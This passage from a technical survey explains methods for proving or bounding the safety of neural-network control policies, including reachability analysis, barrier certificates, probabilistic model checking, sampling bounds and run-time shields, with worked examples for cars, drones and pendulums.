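These proofs cover all states in a chosen starting set, which is usually tiny. The unicycle, a simple model of a car, starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians and its speed to within 0.01. Covering a floor of 10 by 10 units, every heading, and speeds up to 1.5 would take almost four billion such boxes. At ten seconds per box, that is over 1,000 years of computing. (This is a crude estimate, since a tool could use larger boxes in easy regions and many computers at once.)

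The allowed disturbances are small too. Of the nine systems in the comparison with CLIPPER, only the unicycle has any disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. In the car-following problem, the car ahead always brakes the same way, so the proof does not cover a driver who brakes harder. The robot in the navigation problem avoids one stationary obstacle. A moving obstacle would add its position and velocity to the state.

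A small change to the model can change whether a policy meets its safety requirement. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian during the second half of a one-second run. Three tools in the 2026 competition proved that it does in a model where the pendulum moves continuously and the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The requirement fails in the version that Akinwande and colleagues used, where the pendulum also moves in steps of 0.05 seconds. It also fails in immrax's model, where the network updates its action continuously. Yet Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated.

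### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts at the other end, with the unsafe states, and computes every state from which the system could reach them. It covers a whole region of starting states in one calculation. Let l(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is zero or negative in unsafe states. The method computes V(x, t), the smallest margin that the system can reach between time t and the horizon T if every disturbance is as harmful as possible. At the end, V(x, T) = l(x). In discrete form, earlier values follow from later ones:

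V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + Δt) over all allowed disturbances

The policy is safe from state x if V(x, 0) is positive.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, extended this to controllers that only have an estimate of the state. They assume that each estimate is off by at most a known amount, and treat the estimation error as another disturbance. In their first example, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, using a network that estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. Each calculation used a grid of about a million states and took at most two seconds. They found that the aircraft was safe from its planned starting state as long as the estimation errors stayed within bounds that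 contained 99.68% of the errors on the test images. With slightly wider bounds, the controller was no longer safe. They then repeated the calculation for other controller settings and found some that were safe.

This is a hard guarantee about the aircraft's movement, but it depends on an error bound from test data. About one test image in 300 produced an error above that bound, and the proportion could be much higher in fog or unfamiliar light.

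Their second example is a rover that drives in the dark, so its position estimate gets worse until it turns on its headlights. Random simulation with 10,000 runs from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found. In a simplified version with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues also compared the method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets. NNV's estimate of the unsafe region was 1.9 times larger at a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times larger at 2.5 seconds.

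The main limitation is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The full rover problem used 100 points for each of three state variables and time, or 100 million in total, and bounding the network's actions over this grid took half an hour. At the same resolution, the quadrotor's 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points, not counting time. A standard grid solver also only approximates V, so its result is less rigorous than an over-approximated set unless the numerical error is bounded.

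### Proofs for unlimited time

Longer horizons make reachability harder, but there is a way to cover unlimited time without following the system step by step. An inductive invariant is a set I of states with three properties:

- I contains every allowed starting state.
- I contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in I, the policy's action leads to another state in I, whatever the allowed disturbance.

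The system starts in I and can never leave it, so it never becomes unsafe. For the robot that rolls towards a mark, I = [−0.02, 1.1] works, even if u is only within 0.01 of 0.5x. The lowest possible next state is 0.5 × (−0.02) − 0.01 = −0.02, and the highest is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.01 = 0.56. Checking a single step therefore proves that the robot never hits the wall. The check still needs tight bounds. A tool that bounded u separately from x would get [−0.58, 1.12] for the next state and fail, because that interval extends outside I.

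A barrier function describes such a set with a formula. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a continuous function h that is zero or positive in all starting states and negative in all unsafe states. The system must also never leave the set where h ≥ 0. In continuous time, the system can only leave by crossing the boundary, where h = 0, so this condition only needs checking there.

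For the car that approaches an obstacle, with braking of up to 5 m/s², one candidate is

h(d, v) = d − 1 − v²/10

The function h is zero or positive if the car can still stop at least a metre from the obstacle. At 20 m/s, the boundary, where h is zero, is 41 metres from the obstacle. In continuous time the distance falls at rate v and the speed falls at rate a, so h changes at the rate v(a/5 − 1), which is negative unless the car brakes fully. To prove the policy safe for ever, it is therefore enough to prove that the network brakes fully in every state on the boundary. Existing tools can check this because it concerns only single decisions.

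The barrier function has to suit the policy. A cautious policy that brakes at 3 m/s² from further away also never crashes, but we cannot prove this with the same h, because the network might not brake fully on the boundary. Replacing v²/10 with v²/6 fixes the problem. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a more general version of this approach, called VerSAILLE, which allows the network a range of safe control choices, like the condition that Prebet and colleagues proved for their highway.

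A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease along every path towards the target. If the robot's policy is exactly u = 0.5x, then V(x) = x² qualifies, because each step reduces it to a quarter of its value. This V does not prove that the robot avoids the wall on the way. All starting states have V ≤ 1.21, but so does every position between −1.1 and 1.1, including the wall. A Lyapunov function proves safety only if there is some level c such that V ≤ c in every starting state and V > c in every unsafe one.

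These functions are hard to find by hand for complicated systems, so researchers often train a neural network to represent them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes the usual loop. A learner trains the policy and the certificate together, and a verifier checks the certificate's conditions. They repeat this until the check succeeds or time runs out.

The verifier has to check every relevant state, because the proof of safety over unlimited time fails if the system can leave the set at even one point on the boundary. In discrete time, it also has to check states inside the set, because the system can jump out from well inside without touching the boundary.

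Ren and colleagues developed an exact test for certificates made of ReLU neurons in continuous time. These functions are flat pieces joined at creases, where they have no derivative, so the standard test does not apply. They proved that the system stays inside the set exactly when its motion never lowers the certificate h at the boundary on any piece the boundary runs through. Their algorithm finds one such piece, moves along the boundary to its neighbours, and checks each in turn. Because the test is exact, it can show that a certificate is wrong as well as right, which they believe no earlier method for these certificates could do.

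A certificate isn't limited to a short horizon and can cover a large region of states, but it still depends on the model. Marzari and colleagues also observe that learned certificates move the difficulty of verification to another network without eliminating it.

### Policies with memory and several agents

A recurrent policy has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses to choose its next action. The memory helps when a single observation does not reveal the whole state, for example when another car is temporarily out of sight. For verification, the memory becomes part of the state, so a policy with 64 memory values adds 64 dimensions to a problem that may already be hard with 12.

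Determining which memory values can occur is also difficult. Marzari and colleagues point out that an over-approximation usually includes combinations of values that no real sequence of observations could produce. The verifier may then report a failure that can never happen. They see transformers as another open problem, because these networks process histories of varying length and their calculations are not piecewise linear, unlike those of ReLU networks.

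*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies systems with both memory and several agents. It proves that if linear inequalities can describe the networks and the environment, an algorithm can always settle questions about a fixed number of steps, given enough time. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable in general. The paper's tool therefore searches for inductive invariants, which prove that a system always stays safe, and for paths that enter a loop, which can show that it never reaches its goal. Either search may end without an answer. On simulated tasks with a fixed number of steps, the tool was up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

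With several agents, checking each policy separately may not be enough. Two robots meeting in a corridor might each have a policy that safely avoids a stationary obstacle, and still collide because both swerve to the same side. Marzari and colleagues list the question of when separate checks are enough as an open problem. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this question by analysing all the agents and their memories as one system, but that system grows with each added agent.

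## Bounding a finished policy's probability of failure

Some policies cannot have a hard guarantee, because a bad enough disturbance would defeat any policy. Others are too large for verification tools to handle. In either case, engineers can instead try to prove that failures are rare. If they know the probability of every event in their model, they can calculate the probability of failure. Otherwise, they can run the policy many times and bound that probability statistically.

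### Calculating the risk from a model

A fixed policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, in which no choices remain and each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an example with four positions, A to D. From A, the action "up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. A policy that goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7 produces these moves from A:

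to B: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

to C: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

to D: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Probabilistic model checking calculates the risk from such a chain. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and k = 0. Otherwise,

pₖ(s) = the sum of P(s, s′) × pₖ₋₁(s′) over all next states s′

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. For unlimited time, the step counter disappears and the model checker looks for the smallest solution of the resulting equations. Suppose that at every step a robot crashes with probability 0.01, reaches its goal with probability 0.09, and otherwise carries on. Then p = 0.01 + 0.9p, so its total risk is 0.1.

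Gross and Spieker build the chain by querying the network in each state that the policy can reach, so the number of states matters far more than the size of the network. They tested policies for simplified video games, including one that got a chicken across a busy road with probability 0.7. In another game, a climber has to dodge falling objects. A version of the climbing policy that always took the most likely action never collided with anything, but the actual policy, which chooses at random among several actions, collided with probability 1. This figure has no time limit, so a small risk at each step would be enough to produce it. The climbing game shows how misleading it can be to verify a deterministic version of a policy, as Eliyahu and colleagues did for their video-streaming and scheduling policies.

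The analysis took about two and a half minutes for the deterministic climber, which could reach 8,192 states, and 22 minutes for the stochastic one, which could reach 40,960. The stochastic climber could reach every state that any policy could, because it gave some probability to enough of the actions.

### Intervals of probability for continuous states

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list the states of its chain. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker group the states into boxes. They study deterministic policies on faulty equipment that has a 0.2 probability of carrying out each action twice. Their tool splits a box until the network chooses the same action throughout each part, then computes where the states in each part lead with and without the fault. The bound for a box is the highest risk of any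 of its parts. For a pendulum, computing the bounds over seven steps took up to about 225,000 boxes and 50 minutes.

Stochastic policies are harder, because the probability of each action varies from point to point within a box. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with an interval Markov decision process, a model that gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability between 0.2 and 0.4 in one box, and brakes otherwise. If the risk is at most 0.1 after accelerating and 0.01 after braking, the bound for the box is

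0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046

At the other end of the range, the result would be 0.028. Splitting the box narrows the range and tightens the bound, but increases the number of states to analyse.

In one test, a car driven by a learned policy starts 3 to 10 metres behind another car that drives at a constant 28 m/s. The rear car starts at 26 to 32 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². The best analysis, which used 16,899 abstract states and took two and a half hours, found a collision risk of at most 3.1% within seven steps. A coarser analysis of the same policy took 29 minutes and gave a bound of 62%.

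The 3.1% holds for every starting state in the range, so it is a stronger guarantee than an average. But the horizon is very short. A car that starts 3 metres behind at 32 m/s gains 8 metres on the car ahead before it slows to 28 m/s, even if it brakes the whole time, so no policy can prevent a crash. The bound holds only because this crash happens after the seventh step.

The bound also depends on the shape of the abstract states. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing, using rectangles gave a failure bound of 63% over 20 steps, while using octagons gave a proof, in about the same time, that the ball never stops. A high bound may therefore be due more to a crude analysis than to a bad policy.

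### Unlimited time

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the time limit for systems whose variables are whole numbers. Its models can also include events of unknown probability, for which the analysis assumes the worst case. The tool groups states by whether they satisfy certain linear conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, and calculates the highest risk that the groups allow. If this is below the required limit, the policy is safe.

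If the risk is too high, the tool examines the paths to failure that push it over the limit. Some of these paths may be impossible under the real policy. Others may each be possible only from a different starting state, so their probabilities should not be added together. The tool adds conditions that separate these cases and tries again. When it finds enough real paths, it has a lower bound on the risk, which can prove a policy unsafe.

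The test covered 32 combinations of task and policy, in which small networks stacked blocks, solved sliding puzzles or delivered packages. The tool narrowed its range for the risk to the required precision in 16 cases. The lowest risk among these was between 17% and 19%, which took two hours to compute. In ten of the 16, the policy failed with a probability of at least 95%. In another ten cases the tool ran out of time or memory, and the final range was 10% to 100%. General-purpose model checkers solved only one of the 32.

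### Bounding the risk from successful runs

Testing needs no list of states and no known probabilities, only a way to draw independent runs. Suppose the true probability of failure is at least ε. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Engineers can choose N to make this chance no larger than some small β:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − ε) is negative. If all N runs succeed, the engineers can claim with confidence 1 − β that the probability of failure is below ε. The table shows how many runs this takes.

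| Failure probability below | 95% confidence (β = 0.05) | 99.9999% confidence (β = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 |

For small ε, N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. Raising the confidence therefore takes few extra runs, but a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. This growth is still slower than the inverse-square growth in the method of Mestres and colleagues, which has to estimate a failure rate that may not be close to zero.

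A single failure invalidates the calculation. To tolerate one failure with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, engineers need 1,661 runs instead of 1,375. They have to choose the number of runs before testing because the formula assumes it is fixed, so they can't keep adding runs after a failure until they reach the bound they want.

### Why the number of state variables drops out

The number of runs, N, depends only on ε and β, because the derivation uses only whether each run succeeded or failed. A drone with 12 state variables therefore needs no more runs than a pendulum with two, whereas a grid over the drone's states would be too large to be practical.

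The bound limits how often the policy fails but does not establish whether any failure exists. Suppose each state variable ranges from 0 to 1, and the policy fails in a region 0.2 wide in every variable. With two variables, this region contains 4% of all starting states, and 339 random starts will hit it at least once with probability 99.9999%. With 12 variables, the region contains about four billionths of the starting states, and reaching the same probability takes 3.4 billion random starts.

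Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) prove such a result for individual neurons in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. They bound the gap between a neuron's smallest value in a random sample and its true minimum. The number of inputs appears as an exponent in the formula, so the bound can be too loose to be useful for networks with many inputs.

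Their method, PT-LiRPA, avoids the problem by accepting a weaker guarantee. Ordinary bound propagation is often loose because it overestimates the range of each neuron. PT-LiRPA feeds random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest value at each neuron, and uses these narrower ranges instead. To cover a fraction R of inputs with confidence ψ, it needs

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R

samples for one neuron. This is the zero-failure formula with ε = 1 − R and β = 1 − ψ. (Strictly, it covers only one end of the range. Covering both ends at once takes as many samples as tolerating one failure.) For a whole network, the method uses stricter settings for each neuron so that the errors do not add up to more than the total allowed.

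In a small worked example, the true output lies between −33 and 18.9. Standard bound propagation gives −42 to 24.3, and PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives −34.4 to 24.2. On image classifiers, Marzari and colleagues could certify input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could. But if R is 99.9%, one input in a thousand may still break the bound, and an attacker who can choose the input will look for those exceptions. Marzari and colleagues also give a version that covers every input with high probability, by estimating how far the true extremes lie beyond the sampled ones, but it relies on an assumption about the distribution of extreme values.

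### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation extends the zero-failure argument to problems where engineers choose something as well as test it. They draw N random situations, find the best choice that works in all of them, and bound the probability that it fails in a new one.

In the simplest case, they choose one number. Each run gets a score that is positive if the run satisfies the specification, and the number chosen is the highest threshold that all N runs reach, which is the lowest score in the sample. A new run can have more than an ε chance of scoring below this threshold only if all N runs avoided the worst-scoring fraction ε of possible runs. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, as before.

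With more numbers to choose, a solution can fit the sample closely and still work badly elsewhere. If the problem is convex, which rules out misleading local optima, and has d numbers to choose, the chance of a bad solution is at most

the sum of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i of the N situations. For d = 1 this is (1 − ε)ᴺ again. Training a neural network involves thousands of numbers and is not convex, so this result doesn't apply to it. Engineers can instead finish training first and then use fresh runs to find a single threshold.

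Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this in three steps:

1. Take an existing safe controller, add random changes to its actions, and test whether it stays safe. Increase the permitted changes for as long as the tests succeed.
2. Train a policy that chooses its own changes within the permitted range, with a reward for performance only.
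3. Test the trained policy with new runs.

The third step is necessary because a trained policy does not choose its changes at random. In the experiment, it mostly chose changes close to the limit.

The task was to drive a small robot to a goal past a moving obstacle. If the robot and the obstacle were on course to come within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second, the robot had to turn away in a prescribed direction. A run that broke this rule scored −1, and other runs scored higher the closer the robot got to its goal and the less time it took. Each test used 50 simulated runs. The lowest score was 0.276 for the safe controller with random changes and 0.221 for the trained policy, so no run broke the rule. Since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, 50 runs without a violation give 92.3% confidence that the trained policy follows the rule in at least 95% of runs.

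This is a modest guarantee, and 1,375 runs would have supported a much stronger one. The benefit from learning was also small. The policy's average score over 200 runs was 0.78, against 0.76 for the original controller, and with standard deviations above 0.3 this difference may be due to chance. The policy could change the speed by only 0.002 m/s and the turning rate by only 0.01 rad/s.

### Conformal prediction

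Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the output of any predictor, however inaccurate. Engineers compare its predictions with what happened in n calibration cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a margin that should hold with probability 1 − α, they use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th error.

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come up in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th calibration error. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors, although a bad predictor gives a wide margin.

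*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) verifies policies without a known model. It trains a neural network to predict how the system moves, then uses conformal prediction to put a margin around the predicted state at each step. A starting state passes if the margins around its predicted path never touch an unsafe state. The margins have to hold for a whole run at once, so the method either divides the allowed error probability α among the steps or calibrates on the largest weighted prediction error in each run.

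They calibrate on 1,000 runs with α = 0.1 and then check N = 2,000 new starting states. If a fraction v of these pass, their bound on the probability of a safe run is

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root allows for the limited number of starting states, and δ = 0.05 is the chance that this allowance is too small. Even if every state passes, the result is (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.829. The formula assumes that the margins hold with 90% probability from each starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α avoids this assumption and lowers the best possible result to 0.826.

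Ma and colleagues also train policies to do well on this check. They tested the method on seven tasks, including lane following, drone flight and a simulated car with a 72-dimensional state. When balancing a pole on a cart, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five other training methods produced a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Other methods matched Ma and colleagues' guarantees on some drone tasks, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still.

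For a single finished policy, counting failures gives a much stronger bound. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, the zero-failure formula would give 95% confidence that the policy is safe in at least 99.7% of runs, compared with at most 83% here. The margins are still useful as a training signal and for identifying doubtful starting states. Engineers can also check them against a new forbidden area without new runs, provided that the area doesn't change how the policy acts. Run-time safeguards can put similar margins around the predicted movements of other agents.

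### Testing conditions, averages and retraining

A sampled bound holds only for runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. Suppose a policy crashes whenever the car ahead brakes hard, which happens in one test run in 1,000. The policy has about a 25% chance of passing all 1,375 runs, and the resulting claim of a failure rate below 1% would be true in testing. But if hard braking happens in one run in 20 on real roads, the policy crashes in 5% of runs there. If engineers can show that no situation is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most c × ε.

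The bound is also an average over starting states, so a policy with a failure rate below 1% may still fail every time in some small region. Testing each region separately solves this but requires many more runs. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 100 regions, with a total β of 10⁻⁶, engineers need 1,833 runs per region, or 183,300 altogether. If the regions form a grid, their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which removes the main advantage of sampling.

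A retrained policy needs new runs, and repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a policy, each of which fails 1% of the time, and tests each one with 299 runs. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team could then publish a bound that looks valid but is wrong. Dividing β by 20 keeps the total chance of a false claim at 5%, but raises the number of runs per version from 299 to 597.

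## How a run-time safeguard keeps every action safe

A run-time safeguard checks each action just before the system carries it out, whichever policy proposed it, so it still works after engineers retrain the policy. Krasowski and colleagues express the check as a safety function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the safeguard has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

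Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough, because a car that has not hit anything may already be going too fast to stop in time.

### Proof by induction

A safeguard therefore needs a stronger condition. It may set φ(s, a) = 1 only if every next state s′ that the model allows after action a

- satisfies the safety specification, and
- has at least one action a′ with φ(s′, a′) = 1.

Call a safe state with at least one such action a verified state. Suppose the system starts in a verified state and the safeguard lets it take only verified actions. If the system is in a verified state at time t, a verified action exists and the system takes one. By the condition above, every possible next state is also a verified state, so the system is in a verified state at time t + 1. By induction it always is, and it never violates the specification. (If a run ends after a fixed number of steps,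 the last state only has to be safe, because no action follows it.)

The condition must hold for every possible next state. If the model includes gusts of wind or a range of braking strengths, one action can lead to many states, and the proof fails if any of them has no verified action.

φ appears twice in the condition, so the condition does not provide a way to compute φ. A function that rejects every action in every state would satisfy it but leave no verified state to start from. To get a useful φ, engineers either compute a suitable set of states in advance or have the safeguard search for a safe plan at every step.

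### An invariant set computed in advance

An invariant set I contains only safe states, and each of them has an action that keeps the system in I under every allowed disturbance. This requirement is weaker than the one for verifying a policy, where the policy's own action must keep the system in the set. The safeguard sets φ(s, a) = 1 if every possible next state lies in I. The induction then works because every state in I has at least one action with φ(s, a) = 1.

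Krasowski and colleagues built safeguards of this kind for a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Their invariant sets have flat faces, and the possible next states form a zonotope with a centre c and several vectors g₁, g₂, … along which it extends. If a face consists of the points x with n·x = q, the next states stay on the correct side of it when

n·c + |n·g₁| + |n·g₂| + … ≤ q

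The safeguard accepts the action if this holds for every face, and checking each face takes only a few multiplications and additions. None of the safeguarded systems violated the specification, while the same learning algorithms without a safeguard still violated it after training had converged. Krasowski and colleagues' method for computing invariant sets also works for larger systems, but converting the result into a list of faces then takes too much computation.

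### A plan found at run time

Alternatively, the safeguard can search at every step for a plan, a sequence of actions that begins with the policy's proposed action, keeps the system safe, and brings it to a terminal set. The terminal set is a small invariant set with a known controller, such as the states in which a car is standing still. If the safeguard finds a plan, the system carries out the first action and the safeguard stores the rest. At the next step, the safeguard searches again with the policy's new proposal. If this search fails, the system follows the stored plan until a later search succeeds or the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

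A failed search is harmless because the system still has the rest of its previous plan. The safeguard can treat a search that runs out of time as a failed one, as Bastani (2019) points out for a related method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*.

The stored plan also has to work under every allowed disturbance. A list of braking commands that stops a car on a dry road may be too weak on a wet one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to tighten the constraints so that the planner must keep an extra distance from the unsafe states, large enough to absorb the effect of the disturbances.

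The terminal set can be much smaller than an invariant set that has to contain every state in which the system operates, because the plan connects the current state to the terminal set. For a car, the terminal set can consist of the states in which it stands still, even though the car spends most of its time moving.

### The braking car

For the car, the fallback controller brakes fully, and the terminal set contains the states in which the car stands still short of the obstacle. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration a for a step of length T. The car travels vT + aT²/2 during the step and ends it with a speed of v + aT. If it is still moving, it then needs a further (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop, where b is the weakest full braking that the model allows. So φ(s, a) = 1 if

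d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The table applies this to a car that is 16 metres from the obstacle, travels at 10 m/s and chooses a new action every 0.5 seconds.

| Proposed action | Weakest braking in the model | Distance during the step | Stopping distance afterwards | Total | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 5 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 1 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5.25 m | 12.1 m | 17.35 m | 0 |
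| Coast | 4 m/s² | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | 0 |
| Brake fully | 4 m/s² | 4.5 m | 8 m | 12.5 m | 1 |

With the 5 m/s² model, the car coasts for one step and is then 11 metres away. Coasting for another step and then braking to a stop would take 15 metres, so the safeguard rejects coasting and brakes. If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the car stops 1 metre from the obstacle. From there, the safeguard would accept another half-second of acceleration at 2 m/s², because the car would move only 0.25 metres and need 0.1 metres to stop. The policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action the safeguard accepts.

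If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the same safeguard still allows the first half-second of coasting. The car then hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s, even though it brakes fully for the last 11 metres. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because the model it uses leaves out the wet road.

The fallback also affects which actions the safeguard accepts. With the 4 m/s² model, the safeguard rejects coasting even if the car could easily steer around the obstacle, because this fallback only brakes. A fallback that could also steer would let the safeguard accept more actions, but engineers would have to prove more about the fallback.

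### Shields for systems with finitely many states

For a finite model, a program can compute the most permissive φ by working backwards from the unsafe states. Engineers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of states, such as "never fly over the school for two steps in a row". The program converts each rule into an automaton that tracks the history needed to check it, in this case whether the drone was over the school at the last step. Adding this information to the state turns any such safety rule into a set of states to avoid.

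Koenighofer and colleagues treat the system and its environment as two players in a game. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation whatever the system does. The remaining states form the winning region, which is an invariant set.

For example, suppose a drone flies towards a building at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves that many cells. A gust may carry it one cell further unless it is hovering. The calculation goes as follows:

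1. At speed 2, a drone within 2 cells of the building is in danger, because even if it slows to speed 1, a gust can push it into the building. At speed 3 the same is true within 3 cells.
2. At speed 3, a drone 4 or 5 cells away is also in danger. If it slows to speed 2, a gust can leave it within 2 cells of the building at that speed, which is one of the dangerous states from the previous round.
3. Another round finds no new dangerous states, so the calculation ends.

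The drone can therefore fly safely at speed 3 from 6 cells away and at speed 2 from 3 cells away. If it is 7 cells away at speed 2, the shield lets it slow down or keep its speed, but not speed up.

The time this calculation takes grows linearly with the size of the game graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. A drone with 100 possible positions and four speeds has 400 states, while four of these drones together have 400⁴, or about 26 billion. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed for the check also grows exponentially with the length of the temporal-logic formula. In 2024, Koenighofer and colleagues put the limit at billions of states. Engineers can shrink the graph by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

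More recent work mainly makes shields faster and easier to build. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a model into parts that share information, so that computers can work on them in parallel. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state of a model and gives the policy a list of permitted actions at each step. The tool can also assume that the environment behaves in the worst possible way and permit no risk.

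### Proving a formula or computing reachable states

Theorem proving avoids listing states. The braking condition above is a single formula, and a proof in differential dynamic logic, which was also used for Prebet and colleagues' highway condition, can cover all values of v, a, T and b. At run time the safeguard only has to insert the current numbers. Finding a formula that is both provable and permissive is hard, and usually takes an expert who understands the system.

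Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find the safe set without a formula. When it verifies a fixed policy, the calculation follows that policy's actions and assumes the worst disturbances. For a safeguard, it also looks for the best available action:

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the highest value that any action can guarantee for V(x′, t + Δt), whatever the disturbance

As before, l(x) is the safety margin. If V is positive, some controller can keep the system safe until the horizon, so the safeguard accepts an action if V remains positive in every possible next state. The method handles obstacles of any shape and, apart from numerical error, finds the largest safe set. But Krasowski and colleagues considered it infeasible beyond four state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which extends the method to systems that switch between modes of movement, still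 reports computational requirements that grow exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

Neural networks can replace the grid and handle far more than four state variables, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks to approximate V for systems with up to 80 state variables. On the 80-variable problem, which has a known exact solution, the network misclassified about 2% of the failing states as successful. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to pass through a gate, the network classified 3.73% of all states as safe. The share is small because, from most random starting states, gravity soon makes the quadrotor break its speed limit whatever the controller does. Random tests then certified a set covering 3.65% of all states.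 With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, at most 1% of the states in that set lead to a violation.

Feng and colleagues also trained a safeguard for a simulated racing car that receives a 128 × 128 pixel image of the track. A poorly tuned controller crashed in about half of its runs without the safeguard and in none of 50 runs with it. At 95% confidence, 50 runs without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 6%.

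Set-based reachability works forwards in time, as in policy verification, but the problem is much easier at run time. The starting set contains only the states within measurement error of the measured one, instead of every state the system might start in. The safeguard doesn't need to bound the outputs of the policy's neural network, because the proposed action is already known and a simple fallback controller chooses all the later ones. The safeguard computes every state that the system could reach under these actions and checks that they are all safe and that the last set lies inside the terminal set.

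Krasowski and colleagues report that the computation this method requires grows polynomially with the number of state variables for most ways of representing sets. Their survey includes safeguards of this kind for simulated drones and highway driving, and one for a small physical racing car.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function can also serve as a safeguard. In the earlier example, h(d, v) = d − 1 − v²/10 gives the car's spare room if it brakes fully at 5 m/s². The safeguard accepts an action if

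h(next state) ≥ h(s) − α(h(s))

where α(h) is the amount of this margin that the car may use up in one step. Since α(h) is never more than h, the margin cannot fall below zero.

At 16 metres and 10 m/s, the margin is 5 metres, and coasting for half a second uses up all of it. If α(h) = h, the safeguard accepts coasting. If α(h) = h/2, it requires 2.5 metres of margin to remain, so it rejects coasting but accepts gentle braking at 2.4 m/s². The second choice makes the car slow down earlier, so the car needs less emergency braking later.

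A safeguard needs a control barrier function. A function h qualifies if, in every state with h ≥ 0, some available action satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always satisfies it. Control barrier functions are hard to find for complicated systems, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

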